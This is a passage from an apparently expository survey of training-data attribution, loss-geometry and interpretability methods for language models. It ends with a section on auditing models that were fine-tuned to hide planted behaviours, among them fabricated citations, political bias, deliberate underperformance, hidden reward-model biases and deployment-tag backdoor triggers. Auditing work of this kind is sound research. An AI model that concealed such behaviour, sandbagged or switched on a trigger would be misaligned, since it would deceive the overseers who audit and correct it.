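Guessing would score 50% on the pairs and close to zero on the facts. Removing reflexives or polarity items lowered the model's accuracy to about the level of guessing, which is strong evidence that it had learned the pattern from those sentences. Accuracy on the quantifier rule fell much less. That rule is easy to learn, and the filter had missed about a fifth of the relevant sentences in a hand-checked sample. With only 68 million training tokens, the same removal lowered accuracy from 91.7% to 68.5%.

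The evidence for facts is weaker. On Wikipedia, 261 facts passed the third step because the full model knew them and the filtered model didn't. But the filtered model also knew 158 facts that the full model didn't. Chance differences between the two models would produce about as many changes in each direction, so many of the 261 facts may not depend on the removed sentences. Sindlinger and colleagues offer a different explanation for some of the 158. Removing sentences about Warsaw makes the model less likely to give Warsaw as a wrong answer to other questions, which can lead it to correctly answer Prague for the Czech Republic. Reflexives have a milder version of the same problem, with 354 pairs lost and 103 gained. For quantifiers, 69 pairs were lost and 1 was gained.

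### What the influence methods recovered

Sindlinger and colleagues tested GradSim and two methods that correct for curvature. TrackStar estimates the curvature from compressed gradients. K-FAC is EK-FAC without its final correction, which made little difference here. They ranked sentences by contrast, which means the influence on the acceptable sentence minus the influence on the unacceptable one. For the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens, this is the average share of the top ten that came from the removed set:

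| Property | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronouns | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |
| Polarity items | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Quantifiers after "there" | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Question words | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |

TrackStar did best on facts, with at most 35% on Common Corpus and 26% on Wikipedia. The sentences removed for all the facts together made up only about 1% of either corpus, so even 26% is far better than chance. But most of the sentences the methods ranked highest for a fact did not mention both halves of it.

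The baseline was BM25, a search-engine formula that scores documents by the words they share with a query. BM25 recovered reflexives perfectly, roughly matched K-FAC on question words, and did worse than the best influence method on everything else. The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the two sentences in a reflexive pair differ only in the pronoun, and the researchers had found the sentences to remove by looking for those same pronouns. On facts, comparing the two sentences in a pair hurts BM25. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so any sentence about France scores well whether or not it mentions Paris. BM25 improved substantially when it ranked by the correct sentence alone. In earlier work by Tyler Chang and colleagues, it had beaten TrackStar at finding sentences that state a fact.

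Many of the sentences that counted as misses were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive, but a model could learn from it that "boy" goes with masculine pronouns. Among the top ten sentences for Wikipedia facts under K-FAC, 19% mentioned both names and 66% mentioned only one. Some were just fragments, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these to scaling every gradient to the same length, which gives a name more weight in a short text.

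These results have two possible explanations. The models may have learned partly from indirect evidence, in which case the influence methods were right and the 30% for reflexives understates their accuracy. Or the methods may have picked up resemblances that made no difference to training. Deciding between these would require removing the "his knee" sentences and training again, which Sindlinger and colleagues didn't do. They also used one seed for each condition and ranked a sample of about five million sentences, not the whole corpus.

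Even the correct retrievals are weak evidence of how the model handles reflexives. Of the reflexive sentences that K-FAC found for the largest model, 96.3% contained the same pronoun as the query. That could happen whether the model had learned one general rule for reflexives or a separate rule for each pronoun.

For reflexives and polarity items, the acceptable sentence alone was a much poorer guide to the removed data than its contrast with a matching unacceptable sentence. An investigator would therefore need to write the unacceptable sentence too, which requires knowing what property they are looking for.

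### Groups of examples and disagreeing methods

Even exact influence scores for single examples can give the wrong prediction for a group. Suppose two training sentences state the same fact and either is enough to teach it. Removing just one changes nothing, so each has a true influence of zero, but removing both prevents the model from learning the fact. Adding up the scores would predict no effect. The attention heads in Pythia-1B that compensated for one another posed the same problem. Sindlinger and colleagues avoid it when they filter because they remove the whole set, but the influence methods they test still score one sentence at a time.

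The methods also disagree with each other. Sindlinger and colleagues applied K-FAC with different shortcuts for saving computation and compared the scores on 16 pairs for each property. Two of the shortcuts gave nearly the same rankings. A third, query batching, which Grosse and colleagues used for large models, had rank correlations of only 0.20 to 0.75 with the others. Its top-ten results were affected less, with at most 6 percentage points fewer hits than the best shortcut.

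Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 attribution methods on 35 fine-tuned models covering seven base models and five tasks. They grouped the methods into four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings from a separate model, or shared words. They then tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two training examples another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods came from the same family. Across families, it exceeded 65% only when a word-based method was paired with an embedding-based one.

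Gradient similarity and Hessian-based influence could each be used to predict well which examples the other would select, but their full rankings had almost no correlation on average. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that one method may still substitute for another. But their test fits a separate direction for each query, so a reversed ranking would also pass. Two methods could therefore do well on the test even if one scores as harmful the examples that the other scores as helpful. The study didn't retrain any models, so it can't show which family of methods is more accurate. At most a few of these rankings can be good estimates of the same counterfactual.

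### Which bad advice makes a model misbehave

A model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of harmful material, such as bad career advice, often starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. This is called emergent misalignment, and developers would like to know which training examples cause it. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) asked in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* whether all the bad examples contribute equally.

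Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model with seven billion weights, on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice. Then they asked it 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and sampled ten answers to each. Another language model rated every answer from 0 to 9, and scores below 3 counted as misaligned. To calculate influence, the researchers used the log-probabilities of the sampled answers instead of the loss on a fixed text, and weighted each answer by how far its rating was from the average for its question. This cancels features that good and bad answers share, such as being in English, just as contrasting the two sentences of a minimal pair does.

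They removed a fifth of the training examples in different ways and retrained 12 times for each, with different seeds and orderings:

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| A random fifth | about 45% |
| The most influential fifth | about 40% |
| The least influential fifth | almost 55% |
| The least harmful fifth according to WildGuard | about 47% |

WildGuard is a classifier that rates harmfulness from the text alone. Removing the examples it rated most harmful made no significant difference. When the researchers split the data into tenths by influence score and trained on one tenth at a time, the more influential tenths generally produced more misalignment. Compared with a random tenth, the most influential tenth raised the misalignment rate by about 20 percentage points, and the least influential lowered it by about the same amount.

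These results are some of the best evidence that influence scores can predict the effect of changing the data. The predictions held when models were retrained with many seeds, and they still held when the scores came from only half of the evaluation questions. EK-FAC did only slightly better than gradient similarity, so the curvature of the loss contributed little. Models trained on the least influential fifth gave fewer bad answers even about careers (slightly under 80%, down from about 95%), so the ranking partly reflects how well an example teaches bad advice at all, which explains part of the effect.

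The scores don't show why some examples matter more. Overconfident and plainly wrong advice tended to have more influence, but selecting examples by those qualities worked less well than selecting by influence. The most influential examples also differed between models. On the career and education datasets, some pairs of models had negatively correlated scores, while scores from different seeds of one model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. When Paulo and colleagues retrained OLMo, its own scores generally worked better than scores from Qwen or Llama models.

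Results for another behaviour were much less encouraging. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* tested whether models decline to answer questions that have no answer, such as when AI will take over the world. The researchers used EK-FAC to pick out the most helpful and most harmful 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples, and retrained four models with those examples deleted or counted double. The effects were weak and inconsistent, sometimes in the wrong direction, even though the order of the data was fixed. Giving the examples more or less weight didn't produce a consistent pattern either.

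Rewriting the responses in the same examples worked much better. The model declined more often if the new responses declined to answer, and less often if they answered. Both effects were substantially larger than those from rewriting random examples. The influence ranking was useful for choosing which examples to rewrite, but it did not correctly predict the effect of giving those examples more or less weight, which is what an influence function is supposed to estimate.

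Several differences could explain why deletion worked for Paulo and colleagues but not in the other study. Paulo and colleagues removed 20% of a small, uniform dataset, while the other study removed 2.5% of a varied one. They also calculated influence by contrasting good answers with bad ones, whereas the other study used the likelihood of a set of correct refusals. Nobody has varied these differences one at a time.

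### Measuring a concept instead of the loss

In *Concept Influence*, Matthew Kowal and colleagues (2026) adapt the influence function to estimate how much a training example strengthens a concept, such as malice, in a model's internal activity. The classical formula uses the gradient of the loss on a query, but it also works with the gradient of any other smooth quantity. They replace the loss with a measure of how strongly the concept is present in that activity, so the estimate doesn't depend on which words the model then produces.

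According to Sindlinger and colleagues, this recovers the trait an investigator is looking for more directly, while the ordinary loss tends to pick out examples that share generic features with the query. The loss on a harmful answer about money adds up the loss on every token, and most of those tokens have to do with money, grammar and tone, so a training example can lower the total a lot without making the model more harmful.

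The loss on a single text is therefore a poor description of a behaviour. An investigator doesn't necessarily have to look inside the model, since Paulo and colleagues got useful rankings by contrasting good outputs with bad ones. But a contrast needs examples of the bad behaviour, or at least a judge that can recognise it. Reading internal activity might work on answers that look harmless, provided the investigator has correctly identified the concept inside the network. However, the method would then depend on the network's internal representations and lose some of the independence from architecture that makes loss-based methods attractive.

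### Choosing data to produce a structure

Susceptibilities predict how parts of a network respond to a small shift in the data. In *Patterning*, George Wang and Daniel Murfet (2026) instead start from a response they want and work out which shift should cause it.

If h lists the changes to the data and χ is the matrix of responses, the predicted effect is χh. A developer who wants a particular effect t solves χh = t for h. Suppose adding one unit of computer code to the data raises one internal measurement by 2 and a second by 1, while adding one unit of dialogue raises both by 1. To raise the first by 1 and leave the second unchanged, the developer would add one unit of code and remove one unit of dialogue. The first measurement then changes by 2 − 1 = 1 and the second by 1 − 1 = 0.

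The calculation becomes unreliable when the network's parts respond almost identically to changes in the data. Suppose a unit of code raises both measurements by 1, and a unit of dialogue raises them by 1 and 1.01. Raising the first measurement by 1 without changing the second then requires adding 101 units of code and removing 100 of dialogue. Those shifts are far too large for a linear prediction, and small errors in the response matrix would completely change the answer. This could well be a problem in practice, because a single pattern dominated the matrix that Baker and colleagues measured. It is safer to shift the data along the few directions to which the network responds most.

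Wang and Murfet trained a small language model on data reweighted along the main directions of susceptibility. They could make the induction circuit, which continues repeated patterns, form earlier or later. This experiment used the susceptibilities to choose an intervention on the data and then observed its effect, whereas matching a response matrix to a known circuit involves no intervention.

Their other experiment used a task in which a network checks whether parentheses balance. More than one algorithm gets every training example right. For instance, a network could check only that there are as many opening parentheses as closing ones, which would wrongly accept ")(" if it came up. The competing solutions gave the same answers on the training data, but their loss geometry differed enough for Wang and Murfet to control which algorithm the network learned. They did this by using the solutions'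 local learning coefficients to choose training data that favoured one or the other. The method needs an estimate for each solution, so the researchers had to know the alternatives in advance.

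## Evidence from different architectures

Nearly all the language models in these experiments were transformers. Supporters of loss-based methods hope the methods will remain useful if the field moves to other architectures. Investigators may be able to run a method on a new architecture, but an LLC of 100, or a correlation of 0.4 between the losses on two inputs, might mean something quite different there than in a transformer.

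### The argument from architecture change

Timaeus, which develops many of the loss-geometry methods, says that training data and architecture determine the shape of the loss, which governs how a network learns and therefore which algorithms it ends up with. The next architecture may have no attention heads, but it will almost certainly have weights and a training loss. Timaeus's rule of thumb is that anyone who can train a model can also sample from its local posterior. Timaeus offered this rule in response to concerns about how much compute it takes to sample large models, but the same reasoning applies to new architectures, because SGLD needs only the gradients that training already computes.

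Some safety researchers reply that a theory can be general and correct without being useful. They argue that when the LLC marked stages of learning in small transformers, almost any measurement would have shown a large change, and researchers could check the answer directly. They would be more impressed if the theory predicted how a model will behave in a case where simpler tests can't. Timaeus conceded in early 2025 that its results hadn't yet established a benefit for safety, and aimed to demonstrate one in frontier models within 6 to 12 months. Wang and Murfet later used the theory to choose data that controlled which parenthesis-checking algorithm a network learns. This partly answers the objection, but it is still a toy task.

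### A map of a thousand models

The largest comparison between models uses only their outputs. In *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector*, Oyama, Yamagiwa and colleagues (2025) ran 1,018 models on the same 10,000 texts and recorded the log-probability each model assigned to each text. A model's 10,000 values form its log-likelihood vector. After some centring, the squared distance between two models' vectors approximates the KL divergence between the models.

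To see why, let d(x) be log p_A(x) − log p_B(x) for two models A and B. KL(A, B) is the average of d over texts drawn from A. Since p_B(x) = p_A(x)·e^(−d(x)), and B's probabilities add up to 1, the average of e^(−d) over those texts must be 1. For small d, e^(−d) is about 1 − d + d²/2, which gives

average of d ≈ ½ × average of d²

The average of d is therefore tiny, of the same order as d², and its square is negligible. This makes the average of d² nearly equal to the variance of d. If the test texts come from a distribution close to both models, the variance over those texts is about the same, so

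KL(A, B) ≈ ½ Var(d) ≈ ‖q_A − q_B‖² / 2N

where N is the number of texts. To get q, the researchers subtract each model's mean over the texts, and then each text's mean over the models. (The second subtraction cancels when comparing two models.)

Here is a case with two models, three texts and invented log-probabilities:

| Text | Model A | Model B | A minus its mean | B minus its mean | Difference |
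|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −101 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −120 | −119 | −20 | −18 | −2 |
| 3 | −80 | −83 | 20 | 18 | 2 |

The squared distance is 0 + 4 + 4 = 8, and dividing by 2 × 3 gives an estimated KL divergence of 1.33 nats per text. If the texts average 100 bytes, that is 0.0133 nats per byte, or 0.019 bits per byte. Model A's mean is higher by 1, but centring removes this difference and any other error that shifts all of a model's scores equally.

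Models from the same family clustered together on the resulting map, as did models specialised for code. A linear formula fitted to the vectors predicted models' average scores on six benchmarks with a correlation of 0.976. That correlation is probably inflated, because many of the models are fine-tuned versions of one another and close relatives could appear in both the fitting and test sets. Models that had trained on the Pile, the collection from which the texts came, also stood out on the map because they gave the texts higher probabilities than their benchmark scores would suggest.

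The derivation assumes that d is small, which it isn't for most pairs of real models. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, applied the same formula to many kinds of change:

| Models compared | Typical estimate, in bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Pythia-410M trained from different seeds | 0.1 |
| A model before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 |
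| A model before and after rounding its weights to 8 bits | 0.44 |
| Two random models from the same family | 0.95 |
| Two random models from any families | 2.2 |

The texts themselves take only about 0.71 bits per byte to encode, so an extra 2.2 bits is hard to take literally. The larger values are safer to use for ranking distances. They also don't track changes of mechanism. Rounding the weights presumably leaves a model's algorithms mostly alone, while a new seed can change how many attention heads carry an answer, yet the estimate for rounding is over four times as large. (The two figures come from different sets of models, which may explain part of the gap.)

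Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) extended the approach to answers in *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, recording the probability that each of 552 models assigned to fixed responses to given prompts. To check the distances between models, they also had models write their own responses and estimated the KL divergence directly from those. The two estimates had a rank correlation of 0.94 among eight models and 0.83 among 24, so the approximation ranks distances well even where its assumption fails. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompts shifted the models' vectors, as did repeating each prompt. Making both changes produced a shift close to the sum of the two separate shifts.

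They also subtracted the log-probability of each response without its prompt, to measure how much the prompt helps. In all four pairs of models they compared before and after further training, the average of this measure rose on texts that matched the training data and fell on another set. So these maps are sensitive to what a model trained on. Since model families differ in data as well as design, the maps can't show how much of the distance between two families comes from architecture.

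### Same data, different architectures

Separating the two requires training different architectures on the same text. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, did this with Llama, a transformer, and Mamba, a state-space model, which reads text in order and compresses everything so far into a state of fixed size. Their own models had about 420 million weights, and they added published models for a total of more than 6,000 checkpoints. For each checkpoint they plotted the loss on one dataset against the loss on another. The points followed a curve of the form

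L_y ≈ K·(L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

where L_x and L_y are the two losses, E_x and E_y are the lowest values they can reach, and K and κ are fitted constants. If a design choice changes what a model learns at a given level of skill, its checkpoints should fall on a different curve.

Changing the training data moved the curve substantially, but switching from Llama to Mamba, changing the model's size, or changing the optimiser's settings hardly moved it. Two models that train on the same data and reach the same training loss should therefore do about equally well on other tasks, even if their architectures differ.

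Losses seem to mean much the same in Llama and Mamba, which makes them useful for comparing the two designs. They are less useful for learning about mechanisms, because the two architectures move information between tokens in quite different ways and average losses barely reflect the difference. Mayilvahanan and colleagues leave open whether the architectures have converged on similar solutions or reach similar losses in different ways.

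### The missing comparison of loss geometry

Loss geometry might settle that question, but no published study appears to have compared loss kernels, LLCs or susceptibilities across architectures trained on the same data. Researchers have run the methods on several architectures. For example, Adam and colleagues computed loss kernels for a small transformer and the image network Inception-v1, but those networks had different tasks, so their kernels can't be compared.

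The nearest evidence comes from varying model size and random seed rather than architecture. The token clusters that Gordon and colleagues found in Pythia-14M persisted in Pythia models up to 100 times larger. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports that four copies of a three-million-weight transformer, trained from different seeds, developed a very similar overall pattern of susceptibilities, even though different heads performed functions such as induction in different copies. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on which head performs which function, but it could still depend on the model having attention heads.

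Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M are suitable for a direct test because they were trained on the same text with the same tokenizer. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) has already compared their internal features. The loss kernel looks like the best method to try, because its rows and columns are inputs. Both models would yield a matrix of the same size for the same probe set, so a researcher could check whether the same pairs of inputs have correlated losses in both models. Susceptibilities are harder to match up, since their columns are components and a Mamba block has no attention heads, but a researcher could still check whether tokens that are neighbours in one model are neighbours in the other.

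The sampler's settings would complicate any such test. The same localization strength γ would let weights in both models move about equally far, but a movement of 0.01 can have a large effect in one design and almost none in another. The earlier one-weight losses w² and 100w² give LLC estimates of 0.08 and 0.48 at commonly used settings, although the true LLC is 1/2 for both. Two designs that compute the same function could have these losses if one multiplies its weight by ten before using it. Someone who saw only the estimates would conclude that the data constrain one network about six times as much as the other.

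Even within a single model, the distance between weights is an unreliable guide to how much the outputs have changed. Kishino and colleagues found that, late in the training of Pythia models, the squared distance the weights had moved grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, while the squared distance between log-likelihood vectors grew as about the 0.2 power of the number of steps. Ten times as many steps would multiply the squared distance by about 10 for the weights but only about 1.6 for the outputs. Matching samplers by how much they change a model's predictions, as Ji and colleagues did within Pythia-1B, would probably be a fairer way to compare architectures than using the same γ.

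### What still ties the methods to a design

Even methods that ignore what the layers do make some assumptions about the model:

| What the method relies on | Where a new design causes trouble |
|---|---|
| Tokenizer | Losses on whole texts are comparable per byte, but losses on single tokens don't line up if models divide words differently |
| Layer types | EK-FAC needs a new derivation for layers that don't multiply their input by a weight matrix |
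| Chosen components | Susceptibilities need someone to divide the network into meaningful parts |
| Sampler settings | The same γ allows different amounts of change |
| Differentiability | Gradients miss abrupt switches inside the network |
| A usable likelihood | Some models don't supply the exact probability of a text, or didn't train to raise it |

Abrupt switches are already common. Many current models use mixture-of-experts layers, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small networks called experts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites models with 8 to 256 experts per layer, and some with more. Suppose a router can pick only one expert and scores two at 0.51 and 0.49. A slight change to its weights can reverse their order, and the loss then jumps. The gradient at the trained weights doesn't reflect this jump, and singular learning theory assumes a smooth loss. Mechanistic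 methods have a similar problem. According to the survey, replacing an activation in one layer can change which experts later layers select, which makes it hard to tell what the replacement itself did.

### Models without an ordinary likelihood

A standard language model writes from left to right, and one run gives the exact probability of a text. A diffusion language model starts with blanks or noise and fills in several positions at a time over repeated passes. It can produce the same text through many different sequences of steps, and the exact probability is a sum over all of them.

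Some models fill in the blanks of a text one at a time, in random order. Such a model might produce a two-word text with probability 0.4 if it fills the left blank first, and 0.12 if it fills the right one first. The true probability is the average, 0.26, whose logarithm is −1.35. A ten-word text has more than 3.6 million possible orders, so in practice researchers sample a few and average the logarithms of their probabilities. In the two-word example, averaging the logarithms gives −1.52, which is only a lower bound on the true log-probability.

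An investigator can still use loss-geometry methods with such a bound, since the bound has gradients and training usually optimizes it. But the bound varies with the sampled orders, which adds noise to every covariance, and a minimal-pair comparison could give the wrong result if the bound is looser for one sentence than for the other. Logit matrices would need a new definition, because the current one requires a model that predicts the next token after a given history.

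Reinforcement learning, which makes a model's highly rated answers more likely, raises a different problem. The model usually still writes from left to right and gives an exact probability for any text, but this training doesn't aim to reduce the log loss. The theory of the LLC requires the weights to be near a minimum of that loss, and after reinforcement learning they may not be. A sampler could then drift towards weights that predict ordinary text better and produce negative estimates.

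The KL divergence that Ji and colleagues measured would avoid this problem, because its minimum is always at the trained weights. It shows how sensitive the outputs are to each weight, but not which behaviour the reward favoured.

Influence functions are also harder to define, because the model wrote its own training examples and would have written different ones with different weights. The query can use the log-probabilities of sampled answers, weighted by their ratings, instead of ordinary loss, as in the study of bad career advice.

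Even simple comparisons of probability are harder with models that reason in writing before they answer, because the probability of an answer is a sum over all the reasoning that could have led to it. Measuring the answer's probability immediately after the question takes one run, but these models rarely answer without reasoning in normal use.

### How well mechanistic tools have carried over

The case for loss-based methods would be strongest if other interpretability tools stopped working whenever the architecture changed. On the whole, they haven't. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tried three techniques on Mamba and RWKV, another design that carries a state of fixed size from token to token:

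- Steering adds a vector to the model's internal activity to encourage a behaviour. It worked, but often less strongly than in transformers. The largest change in the probability of a behaviour was 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in a transformer trained on the same data.
- The tuned lens reads a provisional prediction from each layer. As in transformers, the predictions improved steadily from layer to layer.
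- Linear probes look for information in a model's internal activity. The researchers trained models to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes trained only on prompts with "Alice" could still recover the right answer in the "Bob" prompts.

These techniques need a stream of activity that each layer adds to, which Mamba and RWKV share with transformers. Tools that depend on more specific parts do worse. Wang and colleagues found almost no matches between individual neurons in Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M. They then trained sparse autoencoders on both models and looked for the Mamba feature that best matched each Pythia feature across a million tokens. The average correlation was 0.74, only slightly below the 0.76 for a second Pythia model trained from another seed.

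The closest matches were mostly simple features, such as those active on a single word or punctuation mark. Wang and colleagues also found that Mamba continues repeated patterns with a circuit much like a transformer's induction circuit. However, Mamba tends to store information about each token one position late, so an investigator who assumed the transformer's timing would look at the wrong position.

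*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports a much less encouraging result, with only 5% of features transferring between Mamba and a transformer. The same paper found a similarity score of 0.78 for activations but only 0.23 for function, so features can be active on the same tokens and still have different functions. The two results therefore conflict less than they seem to. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (2026) describes a comparable split, in which the two kinds of model represented individual semantic relations similarly but text in general quite differently.

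The worry about meaning therefore also applies to mechanistic tools. Researchers can run an autoencoder on Mamba without much trouble, but a feature with a familiar label may not have its usual role. They can at least change the feature and see how the output changes. The corresponding test for a cluster in a loss kernel would be to retrain on altered data or perturb selected weights in both architectures, but nobody seems to have tried this.

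### How far models in use have moved

Most models in use in late 2026 that depart from the standard transformer change only part of it. *SpectralShift* (2026) lists MiniMax-01, Nemotron-H, Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear among recent models that have adopted linear attention, which keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of a record of every earlier token. These models are hybrids that still use ordinary attention in some layers. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that other 2026 releases, including Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and models from MiniMax and LongCat, use sparse attention, which processes each token using only some of the earlier ones.

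Hybrid models contain parts familiar to mechanistic researchers, but those parts may depend on unfamiliar ones. In the hybrids that *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) examines, ordinary attention retrieves information from earlier in the text, and the linear layers help determine which information it retrieves. The finding held for two kinds of linear layer, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2. A researcher who studied only the attention heads would have found where the retrieval happens but missed part of what controls it.

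Hybrids would also be a useful test for loss geometry. They have attention heads and linear layers in the same network, trained on the same data with the same tokenizer, so a researcher could compare the susceptibilities of both kinds of component without matching two separate models.

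## Audits of models with planted hidden behaviour

To evaluate a method for finding concealed behaviour, researchers need models that they know are concealing something. Models that became deceptive on their own are hard to obtain, so researchers plant a behaviour by fine-tuning, often train the model not to reveal it, and then test whether an auditor can find it.

### Questioning a model that won't confess

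In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. These include inventing citations about AI safety and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

The researchers planted each behaviour in four models. Two learned it from conversations that demonstrate it, and two from 40,000 invented documents about tests in which the model had shown it. At first the models often admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained all of them on conversations with the admissions edited out. For half of the models, they also penalised the original admissions.

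The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It talked to the model and then wrote ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if another language model judged any of the guesses correct. The researchers ran this 16 times on each model with each set of tools, which makes 896 runs per set:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion: the model continues raw text, from openings that a helper model writes | 58.0% |
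| User sampling: the model writes the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling: the model continues an answer that a helper model has begun | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Any one of the three techniques above, without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Pushing the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper mattered because the agent made poor use of the techniques by itself. When it had plain text completion, it never tried it in two thirds of the runs. All the tools that read or change activations did worse than the top three, and how much they helped depended on the model's training:

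| Source of the behaviour | Admissions penalised | Average of five activation tools, compared with plain chat |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | No | 46.9% against 40.2% |
| Documents | Yes | 3.5 points lower |
| Demonstrations | No | About the same, near 34% |
| Demonstrations | Yes | 3.8 points lower |

The success of text completion also depended on how the model was trained. It succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two kinds of document-trained model and 58.0% of runs overall, which implies a rate of only about 31% on models trained on demonstrations. On the hardest group (demonstrations, with admissions penalised), no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve did worse. Much of the best tool's advantage may therefore come from the way the researchers made half the models. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour can easily produce something like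 them when it continues raw text, but a model that acquired a bad behaviour in some other way might have nothing similar to reproduce.

Activation tools did help in some cases. One document-trained model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when someone brought up specific legislation. Using plain chat, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to AI governance, it found the behaviour in 8 runs. It did so in 14 runs with another activation tool and in 15 with text completion.

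The benchmark favours prompting, though. Sheshadri and colleagues confirmed that each planted behaviour appeared in the model's answers, and the agent had to describe that behaviour. Some of the behaviours, such as flattery, appear in almost any conversation. A model that gave good answers for a concealed reason couldn't have been included, because its answers wouldn't have shown the planted behaviour. Several of the activation tools also read the model's activity on only 50 generic prompts, which might never have triggered a behaviour that needs a particular context. And since every model had a planted behaviour, the success rates don't measure how often the agent would report one in a model that had none.

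Outputs were much less useful in an earlier exercise, run by Jordan Taylor and colleagues in 2025, where auditors had to pick out the two models among five that deliberately underperformed on certain tasks. A wrong answer looks much the same whether a model can't do better or is underperforming on purpose. According to *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026), the auditors classified only one of the five models correctly.

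### Subtracting the original model

Kocher and colleagues look for traces of fine-tuning in a model's logits. They compare the fine-tuned model with the base model, the version it started from:

1. Run both models on the same ordinary text, for example the first 30 tokens of each of 1,000 web pages.
2. At each position, subtract the base model's logit for every possible next token from the fine-tuned model's.
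3. List the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at that position.
4. Count how often each token appears on these lists, and report the 100 most frequent.

Here is an invented case with four tokens, in which only the top two go on each list:

| Text so far | cake | Monday | blue | of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The train leaves on | **0.9** | **1.2** | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| She painted the door | **0.7** | 0.0 | **0.8** | −0.1 |
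| Prices rose because | **0.8** | 0.3 | 0.1 | **0.9** |

"Cake" never has the largest increase, but it is on all three lists, while every other token is on only one. That suggests the model was fine-tuned on something to do with cakes. Reading the model's answers probably wouldn't have shown this. An increase of 0.8 roughly doubles a token's probability, and if "cake" went from one in a million to two in a million, the model would still almost never write it.

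The researchers compared this method with the Activation Difference Lens, which averages the differences between the two models' internal activations. They used both methods to try to identify the subject of a model's fine-tuning. Ordinary text mixed into the training data makes this harder, so they tested mixtures with anywhere from no ordinary text to twice as much ordinary text as fine-tuning text. The logit method found more relevant tokens at every mixture, and an AI agent given those tokens made better guesses about the subject. This is good evidence that outputs can sometimes carry a clearer signal than activations, at least when they are averaged in this way.

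A harder test used an open counterpart of the Claude variant that catered to the biases of reward models. Its makers taught a Llama model 52 false claims about what reward models prefer, such as recipes that include chocolate, and then trained it to hide them. On ordinary web text, the logit method produced tokens related to at least a third of the claims. These tokens included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language. On Spanish and multilingual text, the method also produced tokens related to colours, which matched a claim about colour words in Spanish answers.

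But Kocher and colleagues matched the tokens to a list of claims they already had. They counted "Tech" as a match for the claim that reward models give higher scores to answers urging people to keep up with technology. An auditor without the list would learn that the model's training had something to do with technology, chocolate and AI, but would still have to work out what the model does with those topics.

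The method works with any architecture, but it needs the logits of both models and currently requires them to share a tokenizer. Outside auditors may not have the base model. If an unwanted behaviour developed during pretraining, the base model would have it too, and the subtraction could remove the evidence. Narrow fine-tuning may also leave unusually clear traces, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that this may make their models easier to audit than models in which a behaviour emerged more gradually.

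### Comparing an answer with trusted ones

Other methods need the weights. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* uses covariances of losses to judge individual inputs while the model is in use (dynamic detection). The investigator needs a small trusted set of examples on which the model is known to work normally. As with the loss kernel, they record how the losses on these examples and on the new input x vary under sampling. The right answer to x is usually unknown, so they measure the loss on the model's own answer ŷ. The score is

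score(x) = average over trusted examples z of Corr(ℓ(z), ℓ(x, ŷ))

and a low score marks the input as suspicious, for the same reason that a trigger lowered the correlation between two sums in the earlier model with two weights.

The researchers tested the method on BackdoorBench, a collection of image networks with planted triggers. It rates a defence by

rating = (fall in the trigger's success rate − fall in accuracy on clean pictures + 1) / 2

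with a negative fall counted as zero. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts the trigger's success from 100% to 10% and costs 4 points of accuracy scores (0.90 − 0.04 + 1)/2 = 0.93. That was also the method's average rating over 25 combinations of trigger type and dataset, when 5% of the training pictures carried the trigger. The best competing method averaged 0.83. If the investigator could compare all the test pictures with one another as well, the average rose to 0.97.

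These ratings are slightly optimistic, because the researchers chose the cut-off for suspicion that gave the best rating, which a real investigator couldn't do. When only 0.1% of the training pictures carried the trigger, the method scored 0.63 and the best competitor 0.59. Part of this fall may come from the rating itself, since no defence can score highly against a trigger that rarely works.

On language models, the researchers measured how often a random triggered prompt looked more suspicious than a random normal one, where 0.5 is guessing:

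| Trigger | Model | Best activation-based detector | Loss correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tag marking deployment | Gemma 2 2B | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| A tag marking deployment | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.976 | 0.992 |
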